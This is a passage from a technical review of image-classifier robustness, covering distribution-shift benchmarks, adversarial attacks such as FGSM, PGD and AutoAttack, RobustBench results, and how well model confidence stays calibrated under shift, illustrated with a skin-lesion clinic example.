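A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether predictions stay the same through a sequence of tiny changes, such as a picture that grows slightly from frame to frame. When the scale changed, an 18-layer network gave different answers for 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. The score doesn't depend on the labels, so a network that gave the same wrong answer throughout would get a perfect score.

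### Collecting different photographs

Software damage has a known cause, but real pictures differ in ways that no one programmed. Several test sets keep ImageNet's classes and change the source of the pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) describe four of them in *LAION-C*, a paper that introduces a newer benchmark. ObjectNet and WILDS complete the list:

| Test set | How researchers collected it | What it mainly tests |
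| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | They repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could | Small, unintended differences in how pictures get chosen |
| ImageNet-R | They gathered paintings, sculptures and other renditions | A change of style or material |
| ImageNet-Sketch | They gathered black-and-white sketches | Recognition with little colour or texture |
| ImageNet-A | They kept natural photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Scenes that mislead networks of that kind |
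| ObjectNet | People photographed household objects at home, following instructions | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| WILDS | They assembled datasets from practical uses and separated them by source | New hospitals, camera sites, regions or years |

ImageNet-V2 was built by repeating the procedure used to create the original ImageNet test set, so in theory it should be no harder. Yet networks do worse on it, which means that even a careful repetition produces a measurable distribution shift.

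ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so ResNet-50's low score on it is a result of the selection. A newer network may score higher because it makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-50, or only because it makes different ones. For example, suppose two networks each classify 70% of a pool of photographs correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If researchers keep only the photographs the first network got wrong, the first scores 0% on the new set and the second still scores 70%, though they were equally accurate on the original pool.

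WILDS is closest to clinical conditions, but it can't show which difference caused the errors, because a new hospital brings new equipment, staff and patients at once. ImageNet-C can measure how much blur alone reduces accuracy, but the blur is simulated.

### Searching for the worst change

A blurred photograph is bad luck. An adversarial attack searches for the change that does most harm to one particular network, within a limit called the perturbation budget. If $\delta$ is the change to image $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, robust accuracy is

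$$P\bigl(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\bigr)$$

so a single successful $\delta$ makes the image count as an error. ImageNet-C averages over many kinds of damage, while robust accuracy depends on the worst case for each image.

Under the most common budget, written $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, the attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74. The usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is well below that, but it allows one value to change by about 127 steps if the others stay fixed.

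The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss $J$, then moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x,y)\bigr)$$

Tiny changes can flip a prediction because their effects add up. Suppose that changing any one value by a full unit, the difference between black and white, would shift the gap between the top two logits by only 0.025. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 in the right directions would then shrink the gap by 2.4, enough to overturn a lead of 2, such as naevus had over melanoma in the first section.

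FGSM assumes that the best direction at the starting image stays the best all the way to the edge of the budget, and in a real network it often doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. It recalculates the direction after each one and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\bigl(x_t + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\bigr)$$

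The supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an attack of this form that takes 20 steps, each 0.15 times the perturbation budget. The steps add up to three times the budget, so the attack can reach the edge of the allowed region and continue searching along it. PGD also usually starts at a random point near the image.

### Why weak attacks flatter a network

When an attack fails, a harmful change that it missed may still exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack can lower. The documentation for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, includes a small example from Croce and colleagues. Before any attack, a network classified 46 of 50 images correctly. A simple PGD attack left 29 correct (58%), and two versions of an improved attack, Auto-PGD, left 26 (52%).

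Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench* because overestimates of robustness were common. They test every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and count an image as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. An earlier large study had found that almost all of the robustness figures developers published for their own defences fell when the defences were tested with AutoAttack.

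The four attacks are two forms of Auto-PGD; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction; and Square, which changes patches at random and needs no gradients. Using several is important because a network can resist one attack and fail against another. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports a face classifier with 95.0% accuracy on clean images, trained with a method meant to protect the people in its training data. Its accuracy was 88.8% against Square, 16.9% against FAB and 0.9% against each form of Auto-PGD, and it classified no image correctly under all four attacks.

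Croce and colleagues generally accept only networks that have useful gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation while making a prediction. They set these rules because breaking them, for example by hiding the gradient, often makes attacks harder to run without making the network much safer.

Even AutoAttack can be too weak. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated:

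| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Source of the lower figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse, which filters small variations in the features | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD adapted to the filter |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Added attack images made for a related network |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Auto-PGD plus 30 restarts of Square |

MeanSparse would rank first on the leaderboard by AutoAttack alone, but it ranks second under the adapted attack. Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. One small network on the list has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack result of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is between the two. Its accuracy on clean images is only 44.73%.

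Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 image networks in *Beyond Accuracy* using only FGSM and PGD, and found that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. Attacks that need less compute than AutoAttack can therefore be good enough for a broad survey. But withstanding them is poor evidence that a new defence works, because it may stop the attacks its developers tried and fail against others.

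### Where RobustBench stands

In spring 2026, the newest networks on RobustBench dated from 2024. The robust accuracies in this table come from the leaderboards. The last column, from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), gives the average difference in clean accuracy between defended networks and ordinary networks of the same architecture, where figures for the ordinary networks existed.

| Test | Clean accuracy of the leader | Robust accuracy of the leader | Average clean accuracy against an ordinary network |
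| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% | −8.5 points |

The ordinary networks on the same lists have a robust accuracy of zero. On CIFAR-10, the leader has a robust accuracy of 73.7%, compared with 44.0% for a well-known defence from 2018. Both use adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. The leader also trained on 300 million synthetic images.

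The leaderboard understates how much clean accuracy is lost with that defence. Its ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 94.8% accurate on clean images, only 1.1 points above the leader, but the leader is a much larger network trained on far more data. Bunzel argues that papers should routinely report an ordinary baseline. His matched figures are the fairest available, though those for CIFAR-100 are based on only ten networks.

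*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues against the 8/255 budget because AutoAttack then alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, so the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. That holds for an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but one who does could search for changes that fool both the detector and the classifier, which AutoAttack doesn't try to do.

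A more basic limitation for a clinic is that fog and blur fall outside these perturbation budgets. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on the heaviest fog from CIFAR-10-C. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions, however.

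### Accuracy, accuracy lost and accuracy kept

Once a network has a clean score and a shifted score, there are several ways to turn the two into a measure of robustness. These are results for ImageNet-C, again from RobustBench, using plain average accuracy instead of mCE:

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 21.1% | 35.1 | 38% |
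| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7% | 39.5% | 37.2 | 51% |
| ResNet-50, trained only on restyled pictures | 60.1% | 39.9% | 20.2 | 66% |
| DeiT-B, a transformer | 81.4% | 67.6% | 13.8 | 83% |

AlexNet loses fewer points of accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, and ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105% reflects this. But AlexNet also keeps a smaller share of its accuracy. Robustness therefore declined from AlexNet to ResNet-50 if measured by points lost, but improved if measured by the share of accuracy kept.

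The restyled training replaced each photograph's textures with those of paintings. The share of its clean-image accuracy that the network kept on corrupted images rose from 51% to 66%, but nearly all of this increase came from a drop of nearly 17 percentage points in accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on corrupted images was almost unchanged.

Hesse and colleagues report all their robustness results as a share of clean accuracy, the same ratio that Corso and colleagues use, so their results can also favour a less accurate network. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* that the network with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on shifted data can be worse than another network on both.

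### The line between clean and shifted accuracy

Another measure compares a network with others of the same clean accuracy. It relies on a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues documented in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). When they plotted many networks' accuracy on shifted data against their clean accuracy, the points lay close to a line. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across architectures, training settings, amounts of data and training lengths. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier benchmark papers had found the same pattern.

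The line gives an expected shifted accuracy for each level of clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues had already used it in 2020 to define effective robustness, which is how far a network lies above the line:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{shifted accuracy} - \beta(\text{clean accuracy})$$

Here $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary networks. Researchers usually fit it after a transformation that stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%, but a plain line is enough to show the idea. Suppose ordinary networks follow the rule that shifted accuracy is 1.1 times clean accuracy minus 38 points:

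| Network | Clean | Shifted | Share kept | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 85% | 55.25% | 65% | 55.5% | −0.25 points |
| B | 75% | 51% | 68% | 44.5% | +6.5 points |
| C | 95% | 66.5% | 70% | 66.5% | 0 |

B keeps a larger share of its accuracy than A but makes more errors on both clean and shifted images, so a clinic choosing between the two should take A. C has the highest clean accuracy, shifted accuracy and share kept, but it has no effective robustness because its shifted accuracy is what its clean accuracy predicts. With a line like this one, the share kept rises with clean accuracy even if nothing else about the networks changes.

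Effective robustness is therefore useful to researchers, but a positive score doesn't make B the better network to install. The score suggests that something in B's training helps with shifted images beyond making the network more accurate, and a developer might try to add that to A.

The line can also help estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that the rate at which pairs of networks agree also follows a line, often close to the one for accuracy, and measuring agreement requires no labels. A clinic with several networks and unlabelled photographs from its new camera could measure how agreement changes, fit that line, and use it to estimate each network's accuracy on the new photographs. With the invented rule above, a network with 85% clean accuracy would get an estimate of 55.5%.

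Such an estimate fails if the accuracies do not fall on a line. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and for Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals. The Camelyon17 result matters because a clinic would be relying on the pattern in that kind of setting. Miller and colleagues propose that the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the way the features vary together.

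Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that clean and shifted accuracy can even be negatively correlated, and that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. For example, a network might memorise mislabelled lesions by an irrelevant detail, such as the grain of the photograph, which may do little harm until a new camera changes the grain. They also proved a lower bound on the shifted error for linear classifiers under such conditions. When the points on a plot of shifted against clean accuracy slope downward or scatter, a network's distance from a fitted line is a poor measure of its robustness, and choosing the network with the best clean accuracy may be a mistake.

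### When the test is no longer unfamiliar

Comparing networks by effective robustness also assumes that they were trained on similar data. ImageNet contains few sketches or badly compressed pictures, while a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures from the web contains many of both. A network trained on the web pictures may lie far above the line for that reason alone.

Li, Klein and colleagues argue that most of ImageNet-C has stopped being a test of the unfamiliar for such networks. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images used for training, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur and compression. They also cite evidence that the test sets based on style overlap with the same collection. Their replacement, LAION-C, has six artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

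- **Mosaic:** small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image.
- **Glitched:** strips of the image slide sideways and the colour channels come apart.
- **Vertical lines:** short coloured line segments replace the image.
- **Geometric shapes:** overlapping circles, squares and stars cover it.
- **Stickers:** patches from other photographs cover it.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker.

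The task is to choose among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Li, Klein and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people in a laboratory. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to pick a class. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, averaged over the five strengths:

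| Model or person | Overall | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 88.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
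| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |

The best models did much better than the best people on shapes, stickers and the checkerboard, and about as well on the other three distortions. But the models don't seem to process images the way people do. Models and people tended to fail on different images. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that some models identify the class from bits of background.

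To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, the team trained the ViT-H model on images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. This also shows how much familiarity with a distortion can raise a score, which is why high ImageNet-C results from web-trained models are open to doubt.

The evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to models than ImageNet-C is good but not conclusive. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40. Li, Klein and colleagues also cite models' lower scores on LAION-C, but a test can be hard without being unfamiliar, and they chose the distortions partly because models found them difficult. The EVA models may also have had an advantage on covered images, because their training included filling in hidden parts of pictures.

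### What a saturated benchmark can still show

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are so similar that it barely distinguishes them. Modern models' scores plateaued on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on the full ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, which means that the benchmarks ranked about one in six pairs of models in opposite orders.

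A clinic with blurry photographs may not care whether a model handles blur because it generalises well or because it trained on blur. The model's score on blur is useful to the clinic either way. Results for each corruption and severity are more useful here than the average, which can hide a failure on the kind of damage the clinic's camera produces.

The same high score is weak evidence that the model will handle kinds of image damage nobody has thought of. To test that, a developer needs kinds of damage that the training data didn't include. ImageNet-C can still provide this test for a network trained from scratch on a known set of clean images, because the developer can check what the training data contained.

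## Do a model's probabilities stay trustworthy when the inputs change?

A clinic can keep using a network that becomes less accurate with a new camera, as long as the network's confidence also falls. If accuracy and average confidence both drop from 90% to 70%, a doctor can still use the scores to estimate how often to expect mistakes, and more cases fall below a fixed confidence threshold and are sent for review. If accuracy drops to 70% but confidence stays at 90%, the clinic gets no warning. Research up to 2019 mostly found that confidence fell less than accuracy. Some newer image networks are underconfident on clean images, so a change in inputs affects their calibration differently and the usual correction can be harmful.

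### Confidence lagged behind accuracy in earlier networks

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 damaged versions of each test set, covering 16 kinds of image damage at five strengths. They also trained a network on 37 million online advertisements to predict whether a user would click. They shifted that data by replacing a growing share of the descriptive features with random values.

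Each network's probabilities came from several methods, including plain softmax, temperature scaling fitted on clean held-out data, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. Other versions of dropout and variational inference changed only the last layer, which takes less computation.

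Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities got worse with every method as the shift increased. Expected calibration error (ECE) was calculated for each shifted test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
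| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on damaged images, but much less as the damage increased, and it made calibration worse on the advertisements. The method fits the temperature to clean data, so it can't account for a later drop in the network's accuracy.

Deep ensembles did best on the more heavily damaged images. On the advertisements, their median ECE was slightly worse than plain softmax's, but their median Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385), so their forecasts were more useful overall.

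### How a deep ensemble lowers confidence

To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains several copies of one network on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and averages their softmax outputs. Suppose five copies of the lesion network look at a sharp photograph and each gives naevus 90% and melanoma 10%. The average is also 90%. On a blurred photograph, three copies still give naevus 90%, but two give melanoma 90%. The average for naevus is now

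$$\frac{3\times 0.9 + 2\times 0.1}{5} = 0.58,$$

so the ensemble is much less confident than any of its members. In general, if copy $m$ of $M$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_k^{(m)}$, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_k^{(m)}.$$

The ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the top class. The lower confidence helps when the members are overconfident and disagree more on damaged images. But if all the members make the same mistake with the same confidence, the ensemble is just as confident in it.

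To test whether ensembles did better because they have more weights than a single network, Ovadia and colleagues trained single CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters. These were no better calibrated under medium or heavy damage than ordinary single networks. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members, but five members still need five times as much computation as one network to train and run.

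Performance on clean data poorly predicted which method would cope with a shift. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest clean accuracy but by far the best Brier score when the digits were rotated or moved a lot. However, it was not a practical choice for the larger problems, because it was hard to get working on ImageNet and did badly on the advertising data.

### Newer architectures held up better

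Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of producing probabilities while keeping the network's design fixed. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared different designs in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), testing 180 networks from 16 families on clean ImageNet images and on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer were among the best-calibrated families, and both were also very accurate. Neither uses convolutions (small filters that a network slides across the image). Both remained among the best calibrated after temperature scaling, and their calibration worsened more slowly than that of other families as image damage increased.

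On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the more accurate networks also tended to be better calibrated. Within most families, larger networks had slightly worse calibration on clean images but better calibration on badly damaged ones. Minderer and colleagues concluded that choosing a design for its performance on clean data will probably also improve calibration under shift. This is compatible with the 2019 results, since a good design can help under shift even if a correction fitted to clean data does not.

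The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences in calibration between model families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of a residual network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the models' ECEs on ImageNet were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The researchers suspected that architecture mattered more, but they did not isolate which part was responsible.

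The relationship between accuracy and ECE can depend on the number of bins used to compute ECE. In one check of residual networks on clean images, after temperature scaling, ECE rose with the error rate for some numbers of bins and fell for others. Sampling noise inflates ECE when there are many bins, and this noise is larger for less accurate networks. The main comparisons between model families held under other metrics, including the Brier score and NLL.

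The differences in calibration were also small enough that accuracy could matter more in practice. Minderer and colleagues compared two residual networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. They assigned a fixed penalty to each case referred to a person and a larger penalty to each mistake. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every referral rate up to 70%.

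### Recent networks can be underconfident

Four years later, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that better accuracy no longer brought better calibration on clean images. They compared one network from each of six families. The earlier designs were ResNet, Vision Transformer (ViT) and Swin Transformer, and the newer ones were ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. BEiT and EVA are transformers, while ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformer designs.

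The newer networks were more accurate on clean ImageNet images but had higher ECEs. Hekler and colleagues give these figures for ConvNeXt and ViT:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE as supplied | ECE after temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

ConvNeXt had a high expected calibration error (ECE) because it was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its scores implied. Fitting a single number removed most of this calibration error and left ConvNeXt better calibrated than ViT.

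Hekler and colleagues then tested the six networks on 95 damaged versions of ImageNet, made by applying 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. All six lost accuracy as the damage increased. ECE rose for the older networks, as in the earlier studies, but fell for the newer ones.

The same split between newer and older networks appeared on real photographs. On ImageNet-V2, the newer networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original images, while the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. Every network was much less accurate on ImageNet-A, a much harder set. The older networks' calibration also got much worse there, while the newer networks' ECE stayed stable. ConvNeXt's ECE improved slightly, and the network remained underconfident on these photographs.

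Hekler and colleagues suggest that architecture, pretraining and techniques for preventing overfitting may make the newer networks underconfident, but they did not test these causes. Label smoothing, one such technique, can cause underconfidence because it replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a lower one. With four classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the correct class and 2.5% for each of the others, so a network that matched its targets perfectly would report 92.5% even if it were never wrong.

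### How ECE can fall while a network gets worse

A shift in the inputs usually lowers a network's accuracy more than its confidence. The gap between the two therefore widens if the network was already overconfident, but narrows at first if it was underconfident.

Take an invented two-class network that gives the same confidence to every image in a test set, so that its ECE is simply the difference between confidence and accuracy. On clean images it is 77% confident and 86% accurate. Temperature scaling on those images gives a temperature of 0.67, which raises the confidence to 86%. The same temperature then applies to damaged images:

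| Images | Accuracy | Confidence as supplied | ECE as supplied | Confidence after correction | ECE after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 86% | 77% | 0.09 | 86% | 0.00 |
| Slightly damaged | 82% | 75% | 0.07 | 84% | 0.02 |
| Badly damaged | 68% | 70% | 0.02 | 78% | 0.10 |

Without any correction, the ECE falls from 0.09 on clean images to 0.02 on badly damaged ones, even though the error rate more than doubles and the Brier score worsens from 0.13 to 0.22. A low ECE under shift may therefore be a coincidence. Here the network is underconfident on clean images, and the damage lowers its accuracy by 18 points but its confidence by only 7, so the two errors nearly cancel. A slightly stronger shift would undo this. If the network had started out overconfident, with 86% accuracy and 89% confidence, the same drops would have raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.14.

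The last column shows that recalibration can make calibration worse. The correction raises the network's confidence to match its accuracy on clean images, which still helps when the damage is slight. On badly damaged images, the original lower scores were roughly right, and the correction makes them too high.

EVA behaved like this in experiments by Hekler and colleagues. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth, and three more elaborate corrections also raised it at those levels. Recalibration worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is modest. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

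ResNet and ViT still benefited from recalibration on both sets of photographs. The direction of the correction probably explains the difference. Recalibrating an overconfident network sets the temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence, and this also helps when a shift reduces accuracy. An underconfident network gets a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence when it should be lower once accuracy has fallen far enough.

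After recalibration, the newer networks still had lower ECEs than the older ones, even under severe shift, so these results are not a reason to choose the older networks for ImageNet photographs. For a network such as EVA, however, a developer who expects heavily damaged images may do better not to recalibrate.

### Medical and satellite images

The cancellation did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT to four tasks:

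| Images | Number | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Dermoscopy | 10,015 | Seven kinds of skin lesion |
| Children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four conditions |

On all four datasets, the convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Minderer and colleagues had found that some of the best-calibrated networks on ImageNet had no convolutions, so a ranking based on everyday photographs may not hold for a hospital's images. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit the fine local patterns in medical images, but they did not test this explanation. The ultrasound result is weak evidence because 780 images leave a test set too small to measure ECE precisely.

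Hekler and colleagues then damaged the dermoscopy images in 15 ways, some specific to medicine, such as black corners or writing on the picture. This time every network's ECE rose with its error rate, including ConvNeXt's and BEiT's. Since the architectures had not changed, they attribute the stability on ImageNet to training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures. ConvNeXt still had the highest accuracy and lowest ECE on the damaged images, while BEiT deteriorated least.

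Results were even worse on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) left the weights of 16 image networks unchanged and trained a linear classifier on each network's features. They tested the classifiers on four collections of satellite and aerial images with added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur.

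On clean pictures, accuracy averaged 84% and the ECE was typically below 0.04. At the third of five levels of cloud, accuracy averaged 34% and the ECE exceeded 0.2 for all but one network. Almost all the miscalibration was overconfidence. The networks were nearly calibrated on clean pictures, so they had little underconfidence to offset the 50-point drop in accuracy.

Temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures did not help at that level of cloud. It raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Ensembles helped only partly. Each consisted of five linear classifiers that shared the same features, so their predictions could differ less than those of five separately trained networks.

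The ranking of predictions by confidence also became less reliable, and temperature scaling could not have fixed this. On clean images, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy. This gain shrank towards zero as the images became more corrupted, and for a few networks rejecting those predictions slightly lowered accuracy. Under such conditions, a clinic that referred the model's least confident cases to a doctor would pay for extra reviews but catch hardly more errors than if it had picked cases at random.

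The networks' ranking by clean ECE was also almost unrelated to their ranking at the third level of cloud (Kendall's coefficient 0.07). The clean ECEs were so similar that sampling noise may have decided part of the clean ranking. But the rankings at the third and fifth levels of cloud agreed well (0.72), so the networks had real differences in calibration that the clean test did not reveal.

### What helps under realistic shifts

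In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) looked for practical ways to keep probabilities reliable under real changes in data, rather than corruptions added by software. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Four of the tasks were medical, with changes such as new mammography scanners, chest X-rays from different hospitals and different stains on tissue slides. The other four covered wildlife camera images and everyday objects.

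Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever correction the team applied. A further test showed that pretraining, rather than network size, accounted for this. This fits Hekler and colleagues' explanation for ConvNeXt and the other newer networks.

For single models, the best remedy was to fit the correction on the clean calibration images plus about a tenth as many unrelated pictures of textures. With these pictures added, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a newer method designed for that purpose. The textures helped even when the task was medical and its images looked nothing like them. A texture belongs to none of the classes, so including textures probably raises the fitted temperature and lowers the model's confidence.

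Calibration on clean data often got worse in return. Without any later correction, models trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on low-entropy (very confident) outputs had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but they too were often worse calibrated on clean data. Lehmann and colleagues saw an extreme case in a more elaborate classifier, a Gaussian process, which roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

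Ensembles were still among the most effective methods. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling after averaging gave better calibration on clean data for five of the eight tasks. The inequality for ensembles suggests that this is because averaging well-calibrated members usually raises accuracy and lowers confidence. The ensemble is then underconfident on clean data, which offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift causes, unless scaling after averaging removes the underconfidence.

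Adding textures often made ensembles worse on both clean and shifted data, perhaps because their confidence was already low enough. The best overall method was to start from pretrained networks, temperature-scale each one on clean data, and average their predictions.

All these remedies lower a model's confidence below what its accuracy on clean data justifies. How far to lower it depends on how much accuracy will drop under the shift, which a clinic can't know without labelled images from its new camera. Even a small labelled sample would show whether the model's confidence on those images is too high or too low.

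### When an attacker chooses the change

Robust accuracy depends only on whether the predicted class is right, but an attack can do harm without changing that class. For example, an attacker could stop a clinic from referring a melanoma by raising the model's confidence in a wrong "naevus" prediction from 55% to 95%.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, showed that attacks can significantly harm calibration. They derived a limit on how bad a network's Brier score can get under any change within the perturbation budget, and an approximate limit for ECE. They also designed attacks that target calibration and used them in training to improve it. *CalCErt* (2026) takes a first step towards such guarantees for medical images. It limits how far an attack can move an existing network's confidence, and the network doesn't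 need to be retrained.

Adversarial training improves robust accuracy, but it doesn't reliably improve the ranking of confidence scores. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared several versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same architectures, image augmentations and training budgets. They measured accuracy and AUGRC on clean images and under AutoAttack.

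Two of the stronger defences they tested are TRADES-AWP, which trains the network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images while also disturbing its weights, and IKL-AT, which measures the difference between those outputs in a newer way. These are results for a large network on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation. The failure AUROCs follow from the accuracies and AUGRCs by the formula that links the three:

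| Training | Accuracy, clean / attacked | AUGRC × 100, clean / attacked | Failure AUROC, clean / attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% / 51.6% | 2.8 / 12.3 | 0.87 / 0.98 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% / 55.9% | 3.6 / 11.3 | 0.81 / 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% / 56.2% | 3.5 / 11.3 | 0.81 / 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% / 55.4% | 2.2 / 10.7 | 0.86 / 0.97 |

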